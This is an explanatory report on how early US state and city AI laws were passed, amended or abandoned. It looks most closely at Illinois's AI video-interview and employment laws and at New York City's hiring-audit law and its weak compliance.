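# How Early State and City AI Laws in the United States Were Copied, Amended or Abandoned

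## How does a state or city AI law get made, changed or stopped?

States and cities passed the first US laws written specifically for artificial intelligence. In 2019, Illinois passed what Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks such legislation, calls the first US law on AI in job interviews. New York City followed with a law on hiring software, and by the end of 2026 Colorado, California, New York, Connecticut and Texas had passed broader measures. Other states copied some of these laws within a year or two. Governors vetoed other bills, or signed them only after the legislature agreed to soften them, and Colorado repealed its main AI law before any company had to obey it.

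### Why states and cities legislate

Congress has left most of AI regulation open to states and cities. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that creates broad powers to regulate AI. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive framework by September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

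States need no special permission to fill that gap. The Constitution leaves them a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, and they have long used it to write employment, consumer protection and civil rights laws, often stricter than federal law. The early AI laws build on these existing laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the state's existing Consumer Protection Act and leaves the state's Anti-Discrimination Act in force. New York City's hiring law, archived by AGORA as *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), requires auditors to check software against the sex, race and ethnicity categories that employers already report to the federal government. Cities can pass such laws because their states grant them powers of self-government, called home rule.

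The number of state AI bills has grown quickly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, counts fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, an advocacy group for startups, puts the 2026 number above 1,500. Most bills fail on any of these counts, so little can be inferred from one bill's failure alone. A memo by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), written to rebut White House complaints about a flood of state rules, uses a MultiState count of 1,136 bills in 2025, of which 136 became law. Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Totals differ depending on what each source counts as an AI bill.

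### Two families of law

An automated-decision law governs the use of software to make or shape decisions about individual people. Colorado uses the term "consequential decision" for one that affects a person's access to things like work, credit, housing, insurance, health care or education. These laws usually distinguish the developer, which builds a system, from the deployer, which uses it on people. A firm that sells résumé-ranking software is a developer, and a hospital that ranks nursing applicants with it is a deployer. Under most state laws, Epstein Becker Green warns, the hospital is responsible for its own use of the tool even though another company built it.

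The hard question in drafting such a law is how much the software must contribute to a decision before the duties begin. The wording can determine whether the law covers most employers that use hiring software or almost none. New York City's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Colorado's 2026 act covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, meaning the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

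A frontier law regulates the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models, with the aim of preventing catastrophes. When New York's legislators passed their frontier bill, the RAISE Act, they cited the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons. A typical compute threshold covers any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and must report serious safety incidents to the state.

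A frontier law binds a handful of companies, so a regulator can know them all by name. New York requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. No state has a comparable list of every employer or landlord that scores applicants with software, so an official who wants to enforce an automated-decision law must first find out who is using which software.

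### From committee to enforcement

Colorado's 2026 act took thirteen days to go from introduction to signing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senators introduced the bill on May 1. The Senate's business committee adopted two amendments on May 5 and sent it on by 5 votes to 0. The appropriations committee then reviewed it because it required spending, and the full Senate passed it on May 7 by 34 to 1. The House judiciary committee amended it again, and the House passed it on May 9 by 57 to 6. Both chambers must pass identical text, so the Senate voted on May 12 to accept the House's changes. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

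Few bills have that kind of backing. In many legislatures a committee chair can end a bill by never scheduling a vote, so nobody has to go on record against it. Bills also lapse if they are still pending when the session ends, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Most states hold two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years. Connecticut's AI bill failed in two sessions before a narrower version passed in 2026.

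Legislators can also keep a bill's number and replace its contents. Illinois SB 315 is now a frontier AI law, but Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) traces it to January 2025, when it was a bill amending the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act. Tennessee lawmakers removed most of the content from a frontier AI bill after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

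Once both chambers have passed a bill, the governor can sign it or veto it. A legislature can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, though neither California's nor Virginia's did so for the two vetoed bills in the table below. New York governors can also use a chapter amendment, signing the bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill that changes it. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government in New York, gives a hypothetical example in its guide *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023). Legislators vote to cut a limit on campaign donations from $18,000 to $2,000, the governor signs on condition that they raise it to $12,000, and the $12,000 limit becomes law a few months later.

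The parties negotiate in private and reach an informal agreement. Until the second bill passes, usually between January and March, the original text is the law. Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which the promised amendment had failed.

New York's RAISE Act changed between passage and signing. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025, but it reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December, and she signed it on December 19 after hard bargaining. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, report that the penalties in the bill legislators passed started at $10 million and rose to $30 million for repeat violations. The agreed version reduced these to $1 million and $3 million.

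Laws rarely take effect as soon as they are signed. Legislators set a later effective date so that companies can prepare and agencies can write rules, but the delay also gives opponents time to act against the law. Colorado's first AI act, from May 2024, was due to start in February 2026. The legislature moved the date to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, and then replaced the act before that date. By then a federal court had halted enforcement, on April 27, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Dates can also limit what a law covers. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that Connecticut's hiring provisions apply only to systems that companies deploy on or after October 1, 2027.

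After a law passes, an agency often writes rules interpreting the vaguer terms that legislators left to it, and its interpretation determines how much the law requires. Colorado's 2026 act lets the attorney general write presumptions and examples for "materially influence", and requires rules on some of the act's other provisions by January 1, 2027, the day companies must begin to comply. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a schedule of informal comments until July 13, draft rules on August 11, and a public hearing on October 26.

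Business and consumer groups disagreed at that hearing. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules (EPIC, 2026). The attorney general's office had already said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, which gave businesses less than a delay would. Crenshaw objected that this statement is not binding. Consumers have reason to dislike it too, since it weakens the act in practice without changing its text.

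Who can enforce a law, and with how much money, matters as much as what the law requires. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law includes a private right of action, which lets an affected person sue. Colorado's 2026 act does not, so a rejected applicant who never received the required notice can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue over the missing notice. The applicant can still sue for discrimination under older law. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to run the act in its first budget year and assumed it would need four-tenths of one extra employee.

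Colorado also grants a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before the state can act. If a lender forgets the notice and the attorney general thinks the lapse can be fixed, the lender has 60 days to correct it and avoid a case. Knowing or repeated violators can lose that protection, and the provision expires on January 1, 2030. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has filed and how many cure periods it has offered. Most of the early laws do not require such reports, so it is hard to tell whether companies are obeying them or officials are ignoring them.

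A higher level of government can also override a law, which lawyers call preemption. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress unveiled in 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but leave them free to regulate use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It could therefore block frontier laws but would leave most automated-decision laws in force. States also preempt city laws. Illinois's frontier law, for example, limits home rule, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The three state frontier laws also provide for federal action, since they let a developer meet some of its duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard.

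### Copied, amended, abandoned

A law is copied when its wording, or a distinctive rule from it, reappears in another government's law. Illinois SB 315 is an example of copying, since Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws. A shared subject is not enough, because two states can both regulate hiring software without taking anything from each other.

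A law is amended when legislators change its text but keep its main duties, whether before or after the governor signs. The RAISE Act counts as amended because it lost most of its fines but kept its safety disclosures and incident reports.

A law or bill is abandoned when a governor vetoes it, legislators repeal it or let it die, or officials leave it unenforced after its start date. Colorado's 2024 act is harder to classify. The 2026 bill formally "repeals and reenacts" the same part of the state code, and it keeps the vocabulary of developers, deployers and consequential decisions. But it drops the 2024 act's risk management programs, impact assessments (documents on a system's purpose, risks and safeguards) and duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm). Engine concludes that the legislature replaced the act more than it amended it. That is the better reading, so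 the 2024 act counts as abandoned.

### The main laws, 2019 to December 2026

Four of the measures below start on January 1, 2027. One of them, California's rules on automated decision-making technology, is a set of privacy regulations that never went through the legislature as a bill. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares these rules with Colorado's new act in *A view from DC*.

| Jurisdiction | Bill or law | Family | Signed or vetoed | Effective date | Status, December 2026 |
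|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | HB 2557 (AI video interviews) | Automated decisions | Signed August 2019 | January 1, 2020 | In force |
| New York City | Local Law 144 (hiring audits) | Automated decisions | Became law December 11, 2021 | January 1, 2023; enforcement from July 2023 | In force |
| Colorado | SB 24-205 (AI Act) | Automated decisions | Signed May 2024 | February 2026, later June 30, 2026 | Repealed and replaced; never took effect |
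| Illinois | HB 3773 (AI in employment) | Automated decisions | Signed August 2024 | January 1, 2026 | In force |
| California | SB 1047 | Frontier | Vetoed September 2024 | None | Abandoned |
| Virginia | HB 2094 | Automated decisions | Vetoed March 2025 | None | Abandoned |
| Texas | HB 149 (Responsible AI Governance Act) | Automated decisions, in part | Signed June 2025 | January 1, 2026 | In force |
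| California | Privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology | Automated decisions | Approved September 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Final; not yet in effect |
| California | SB 53 | Frontier | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 2026 | In force |
| New York | S6953B/A6453B (RAISE Act), amended by S8828/A9449 | Frontier | Signed December 19, 2025; amended 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration open |
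| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | Signed May 14, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in effect; rules due by the same date |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Both | Signed May 27, 2026 | In stages, October 2026 to January 2028 | Partly in force |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Frontier | Signed July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Not yet in effect |

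## What did Illinois require of AI video interviews, and what came of it?

The oldest law in the table deals only with software that scores recorded job interviews. In 2019 the best-known vendor was HireVue, based in Utah. Applicants recorded answers to preset questions on a laptop or phone, with no interviewer on the line. Harwell (2019), in *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, reported that the software analyzed facial movements, word choice and voice, then ranked each applicant against others by an "employability" score.

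Employers and vendors trained an algorithm for each role on the attributes of high performers, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. The software then looked for similar signs in candidates, including facial expressions lasting a fraction of a second. By late 2019, more than 100 employers had used HireVue's assessments on over a million candidates, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. The assessments estimated qualities such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", and candidates did not learn their scores.

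HireVue argued that its software was fairer than the people it replaced. In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Eyes on Job Interviews Prompts Law on Disclosure, Data Use* (2019), HireVue's technology chief, Loren Larsen, called human interviewers "super biased" and prone to dwell on an applicant's name or school. A Delta Air Lines executive, whose team used the product to hire flight attendants, said it had made access to jobs more equal. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that nobody had shown that an employer can learn anything from a facial expression. Critics could also point to Amazon, which had dropped a screening tool in 2017 after finding that it rated women lower than men.

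Jaime Andrade Jr., an Illinois state representative, first heard of AI video interviews in a graduate data analytics class at DePaul University. He found that most applicants thought they were sending a short video to a human interviewer, and he concluded that they had a right to know AI was being used. In February 2019 he filed HB 2557, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act.

Andrade's bill set conditions on the use of the software but did not ban it. Its sharpest critic, Representative Mary Flowers, a fellow Chicago Democrat, told the House that the bill gave employers permission to use a discriminatory tool. "You're giving them a way out," she said. Andrade answered that employers were already using the software and that the bill was a first step. The House voted 101 to 3 for the bill.

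### What the act required

The bill passed by wide margins, but the Senate changed it first. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for a weaker deletion rule after its members read the House version. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2557*, the bill as filed, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, the text that became law, differ on every duty:

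| Duty | Bill as filed, February 2019 | Act in force since January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice that AI may analyze the applicant's facial expressions | Notice in any form that AI may analyze the video interview |
| Explanation | An information sheet on how the AI works and what characteristics it uses | Information on how the AI works and the general types of characteristics it uses |
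| Consent | Written, before the interview | In any form, before the interview |
| Sharing | Only with people whose expertise the employer needs to evaluate the applicant | Also with people whose technology the employer needs |
| Deletion | Automatic, within 30 days after hiring ends | Within 30 days after the applicant asks |

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2557* (2019), the Senate passed the amended bill 58 to 0, the House accepted the changes 115 to 0, and Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it on August 9.

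Most of these edits helped employers, but the change to the notice duty also widened the act. A law about facial expressions would have had much less to cover within months. HireVue stopped scoring faces in March 2020 because its research had found that analysis of language was becoming a better predictor (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). The final text refers to the whole interview, so it still covers software that scores only what an applicant says.

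The duty to explain is less clear, because the act gives employers no guidance on how much detail is enough. Employers often knew little about the software themselves, and Andrade believed that only HireVue understood how its scoring worked. A sentence telling applicants that the software considers word choice and tone of voice would arguably satisfy the act, but it would not help a rejected applicant work out what had gone wrong.

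The consent requirement has a similar weakness. An employer may not use AI to evaluate an applicant who refuses, but the act does not require the employer to offer that person another kind of interview. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law and labor scholar then at Cornell University, supported the requirement but warned that applicants who need a job are in a poor position to refuse.

When a recording has to be deleted, the employer must erase it and its backup copies, and must instruct anyone else who received it to do the same. Tyler Diers, the chamber's lobbyist, said automatic erasure would have stopped employers from using old interviews to improve the software, and that some candidates might want to reuse a recording. Those reasons favored employers and vendors, but keeping recordings could also help applicants. Ajunwa had argued that the law should make employers retain hiring data so that independent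 auditors could look for discrimination, which they cannot do with interviews that have been erased.

The act never defines artificial intelligence, so an employer whose software only counts keywords in a transcript has to guess whether the law applies. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth also noted in 2019 that the text names no regulator to enforce it and provides no damages for applicants. An employer that skipped the notice would have broken the law but faced no stated consequence.

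HireVue welcomed the result. In *The Artificial Intelligence Video Interviewing Act*, its chief executive, Parker (2019), told customers to expect "very little, if any, change", because the company already asked for consent and had spent years adapting to European privacy law. For employers using HireVue, the act mostly wrote existing practice into law. It may have changed more at smaller vendors that had never dealt with European rules, but no official was collecting evidence on that.

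### The reports that never came

Legislators returned to Flowers's question about discrimination two years later. *Public Act 102-0047*, in force since January 1, 2022, added a reporting duty for employers that rely "solely" on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must record the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and do not get one, and of the people they hire, and send the figures to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by December 31 each year. By the following July 1, the department must tell the governor and legislature whether the data show racial bias.

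No employer filed any data for the first year, according to a letter that Richards (2023), the director of the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, sent to the governor and legislature. Richards (2024) reported the same for the second year, as did the department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year ending in November 2024. A further report followed in June 2026. Over three full years, the department met its deadlines more or less on time but had no data to analyze.

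This does not show that Illinois employers had stopped scoring interviews. The word "solely" exempts most of them from reporting. If a retailer's software scores 1,000 videos and recommends 200 people, and a recruiter glances at the list before approving it, the retailer can say that a person made the decision. It then owes the state no report, even if the recruiter never changes a name. Other employers may have been required to report and not done so, since the amendment added no penalty and no power to demand records. The department's reports do not distinguish between these explanations, and the department had no list of employers using the software to check against.

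Even full reporting would have left gaps, because the amendment covers race and ethnicity but not sex, age or disability. A system that scores speech or facial movement could disadvantage a person with a speech impairment or facial paralysis. New York City's hiring law, passed late in 2021, used a wider test than Illinois's "solely" and required audits instead of reports to the state.

### Biometric privacy and Maryland's law

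Illinois already had a stronger law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to get people's consent before collecting biometric data, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. A person whose data a company took without consent can sue for at least $1,000 without proving a financial loss.

Applicants have used the 2008 biometric law against interview software. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, they alleged that the company had captured their facial geometry without the consent the law requires, and in 2024 a federal judge in Illinois declined to dismiss the case outright. They relied on the older law because the one written for AI interviews gave them no right to sue. But the biometric law protects face scans and voiceprints, so it may not cover software that scores only a transcript, even if that software treats people badly. Andrade had expected legislators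 to return to the subject and give applicants who suffered discrimination a right to sue.

Lawyers and advocates also expected other states to copy the 2019 act. The nearest match is Maryland's 2020 law, which bars an employer from using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. Maryland's legislature had heard about the same product, and its files include a March 2020 printout of Harwell's article. The two laws share the idea of consent before the interview, and Maryland kept the signature that Illinois's Senate had removed. But Maryland's law covers only facial recognition, while Illinois's covers any kind of AI analysis. If an employer switched from scanning faces to scoring words, Maryland's law would no longer apply, but the employer would still have to notify applicants in Illinois. Maryland also doesn't require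 employers to explain the system or delete the recording on request, as Illinois does. By the definition of copying used here, Maryland borrowed at most one rule.

### A civil rights law instead

Illinois moved away from the consent model in August 2024, when Pritzker signed HB 3773, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general law against discrimination. The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, took effect on January 1, 2026. It goes beyond video interviews to cover recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal and the terms of a job, and it applies even to private employers with one worker in the state for 20 weeks of a year. Parker had argued for such breadth in 2019, when he called scored video interviews "a subset of a subset" of the AI that employers use.

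This time legislators defined artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. They then made three things civil rights violations:

- using AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on the basis of a protected class, such as race, sex, age or disability;
- using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class;
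- failing to notify an employee that the employer is using AI for any of the covered decisions.

Because of the word "effect", an employer can break the law without meaning to discriminate, if its software screens out one group more than another without adequate justification. Texas's 2025 act, by contrast, requires proof of intent, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The zip code ban addresses a familiar form of indirect discrimination by software, since in a segregated city an address can reveal a person's likely race.

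Because the duties are part of the Human Rights Act, they come with enforcement that the 2019 act lacked. A worker can file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which investigates and can mediate. The complaint can then go to the state's Human Rights Commission or to court, and either can award damages. Failing to give notice is a violation by itself, and Epstein Becker Green expects plaintiffs' lawyers to use that.

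The change of approach also had drawbacks, because HB 3773 does not require consent, an explanation of how the system works, or regular testing for bias. A person who suspects discrimination has to file a complaint, but a rejected applicant cannot see how the software treated everyone else. Employers must still meet the older duties in the Video Interview Act, but only when they use software to score recorded interviews.

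How an employer should give notice remains unsettled. The legislature left the details to the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which published draft rules on May 15, 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. The department's *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) would require notice whenever AI output "influences or facilitates" a covered decision. This would cover résumé screening, targeted job advertisements and analysis of a candidate's face, words or voice. The notice would name the product, its developer and its vendor, the decision it affects, the data it uses and a person to contact. Employers would also have to keep records of their AI use for three years.

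Before the draft was published, NFIB, a small-business lobby, argued at a meeting with the department that an earlier version ignored small firms' constraints. The department said in its notice that the rules would cover every small business in the state, and that the cost was unknown but unlikely to be substantial.

On June 2 the department withdrew the draft and canceled the public hearing planned for June 10. It called the delay temporary and said it needed to work further with other state agencies, according to *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Seyfarth. By September the department had published neither a new draft nor a timetable, Epstein Becker Green reported.

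The law remains in force without the rules, and the gap affects job applicants most. The statute's notice requirement refers to "an employee" and does not mention applicants. Seyfarth and Epstein Becker Green both read it as covering applicants, which fits a law that names recruitment and hiring among the covered decisions. The draft rules would have removed the doubt by requiring employers to notify prospective employees in the job posting. Until the department issues rules, employers have an argument for waiting, though cautious ones will include the notice in their postings anyway.

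## What did New York City's hiring audits achieve?

Illinois had told employers to warn applicants about hiring software, but New York City's council wanted an outsider to test it. In early 2020 Laurie Cumbo, a council member from Brooklyn, sponsored a bill that would have banned the sale of a hiring tool unless it had been audited for bias in the previous year, according to CDIA, the trade association for credit bureaus and background-screening firms. Sellers would also have had to supply a yearly audit at no extra cost.

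The version that the council passed on November 10, 2021 put the duty on employers instead. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars an employer or employment agency from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that a city has power over employers within its borders but not over software firms based elsewhere. That study, by a team that included researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, examined how employers responded in the law's first months. It also describes a drawback of regulating only employers, which is that most of them rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how the vendor built and trained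 it.

The council also reduced the range of decisions the law covers. The earlier bill would have required employers to disclose their use of tools for hiring "and other employment purposes". The final law covers only screening for a job or a promotion, so an employer can use software to set pay or choose whom to dismiss without an audit.

Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and it became law in December 2021. Press reports made it sound stricter than it was. In *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, O'Brien (2021) wrote for the Associated Press that the bill would ban automated hiring tools unless a yearly audit showed they would not discriminate. The text requires an audit but does not require that the tool pass it.

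The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for writing the law's rules. The law was due to start on January 1, 2023, but on December 9, 2022, with the rules unfinished, the department postponed enforcement to April 15, citing the volume of public comments, as Epstein Becker Green reported. Two weeks later it released a second draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023). The department issued the final rules in April and postponed enforcement again, to July 5, 2023, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

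### Which tools count

The law applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, "substantially assist" could include any ranking that a recruiter takes seriously. The department's rules gave the phrase a much tighter meaning. An employer is covered only if it does at least one of the following:

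- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose a hospital rates applicants for a nursing job on four factors. The software's score counts for 30 percent, the interview for 30 percent, and experience and references for 20 percent each. The score ties with the interview, so it does not outweigh every other factor, and the hospital does not need an audit. If the hospital moved one percentage point from the interview to the score, it would need an audit, even though the software was the same. Applicants could not see the weights in either case.

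The rules apply at every stage of hiring, so a hospital that relied on the score alone to decide whom to interview would need an audit, even if managers made the final choice.

The council's own text arguably set a broader test. It exempts tools that do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" human decisions, such as junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets. Software that merely supports a decision does not fit that exemption. The council may therefore have meant to separate hiring software from office software, and been less concerned with how heavily each employer relied on a score.

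The department narrowed the rules as it revised them. The September 2022 draft covered output that an employer used to "overrule or modify" a conclusion. Under that wording, a score that moved an applicant from the bottom of a recruiter's list to the middle could have brought the employer under the law. The final rules dropped "or modify". During the second round of comments, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the revised draft covered only tools that wholly or mostly replace human judgment.

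The department did widen the definition of which software is technically advanced enough to count. It dropped a condition that developers must have refined the software with training and testing data or a similar method. A computer must still pick at least some of the inputs and their importance, so a checklist whose weights a manager set by hand is exempt. The change helped little, because an employer could still avoid the law by giving the software slightly less weight in its decisions.

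The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. An employer can use unaudited software to search a résumé bank and decide whom to invite to apply, and the people it passes over have no right to notice.

### How the audit works

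A bias audit compares a hiring tool's results across groups of applicants. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members whom the employer moves forward after using the tool, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply to a retailer, whose software passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women to the interview stage. The selection rate is 30 percent for men and 22.5 percent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75.

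Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be putting a group at a disadvantage and deserves a closer look. The retailer would have reached a ratio of exactly 0.8 by selecting 12 more women, for a total of 192 and a rate of 24 percent.

New York's law has no pass mark. The retailer must publish the 0.75 but can keep using the software. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Employers must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination, but other agencies enforce those.

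Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and works out what share of each group scored above it. The impact ratio compares those shares. The first draft of the rules compared average scores, which can be misleading because the ratio then depends on the scale. If men average 80 points and women 60, the ratio is 0.75. Adding 100 points to every score raises the ratio to 0.89 without changing how applicants rank.

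The median avoids that problem but creates another, because few employers interview the entire top half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women applied and 50 of each scored above the median, the published ratio would be a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviewed only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them were men, it would have selected women at a quarter of the men's rate.

Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In an invented example in the city's rules, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, just above four-fifths, but for Asian women it is 0.33, measured against the highest-scoring groups, which include Hispanic men. Such figures can be unreliable when groups are small. The example includes only 12 Asian women, of whom three scored above the median, and two more would have raised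 the ratio to about 0.56. For that reason, the auditor may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate.

The department left much of the method open. An audit normally has to use data from the tool's real use, but several employers can pool their data, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. A law firm could rely on an audit of mostly restaurant applicants, provided it added its own data. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, for which the department set no standards. The department also does not approve or list auditors. A vendor can arrange the audit of its own product, as long as the auditor has no stake in the vendor or the employer.

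Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and what qualifications it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but under the rules employers need not provide one. Illinois similarly does not require employers to offer an alternative to applicants who refuse an AI video interview.

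### What employers published

Researchers began a pilot search for audits a week after enforcement started. Within a month they had found 19, of which 14 came from employers and five from software vendors that the law does not cover. For the larger search reported in *Null Compliance*, the researchers combined 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates with the pilot's employers and the country's top 100 internship providers, removed those far from New York, and drew a random sample of 391.

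The searchers were 155 Cornell students, who took part for extra credit after an hour of training. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, they looked for audits and notices as a motivated job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They recorded anything that might qualify, and the researchers then removed the entries that did not. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

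| Employers in the sample | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The study argues that nobody can know whether about 95 percent were breaking the law, because a missing audit has at least seven possible explanations, some of them legal and some of them violations. The employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit and be withholding it on legal advice, have sent its notices by mail or email, or have posted everything on a page that the students never found.

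The researchers call this "null compliance". It results from the "substantially assist or replace" test, which depends on how much weight an employer gives a score. Two companies can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not all those required to, so they cannot calculate a compliance rate.

The emails showed how employers were using this freedom. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Some employers' websites were no clearer. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it did not think the law covered its tool.

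Two limits make the low numbers harder to generalize. Employers that recruit Cornell graduates mostly fill professional jobs, and restaurants or warehouses may behave differently. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, the results count against the law's main idea, that applicants would read the audits and decide where to apply. Students trained for the task clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding anything. Most of what they took for audits was something else, such as a diversity report. The audits they did find were mainly tables of ratios, with little or no explanation.

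The 18 employers' published audits included 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths test. But auditors whom some of the same researchers interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The students' data are what one would expect if employers had hidden bad results, but they cannot prove it. One company had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

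An employer with a poor audit has good reason not to publish it. If the retailer in the example above publishes its 0.75, it gives rejected women evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. If it publishes nothing, it risks a city fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so fines could theoretically reach $547,500 a year. But the city first has to discover that the retailer needed an audit.

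The auditors also left some groups out almost entirely. Under the 2 percent rule, they omitted about a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups, which are often too small to measure in one company's records.

*Null Compliance* still credits the law with creating a market for auditors and pushing some employers to measure their tools or stop using them in the city. Whether this reduced discrimination is unknown, because employers do not have to test the human recruiters who do the work instead. The researchers recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want a central public collection of audits and a minimum acceptable ratio, though they admit any minimum would be arbitrary.

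The number of audits hardly grew in the following year. By September 2024 a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies, two of which had removed their reports, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software, told the outlet that the law "has no teeth". The city said it had received no complaints.

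### The state comptroller's audit

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. In testimony to the council, it described its approach as "education-first" and called hiring software "an issue area outside the scope of the agency". It received few complaints, but applicants who never learn that software rejected them would not know to complain.

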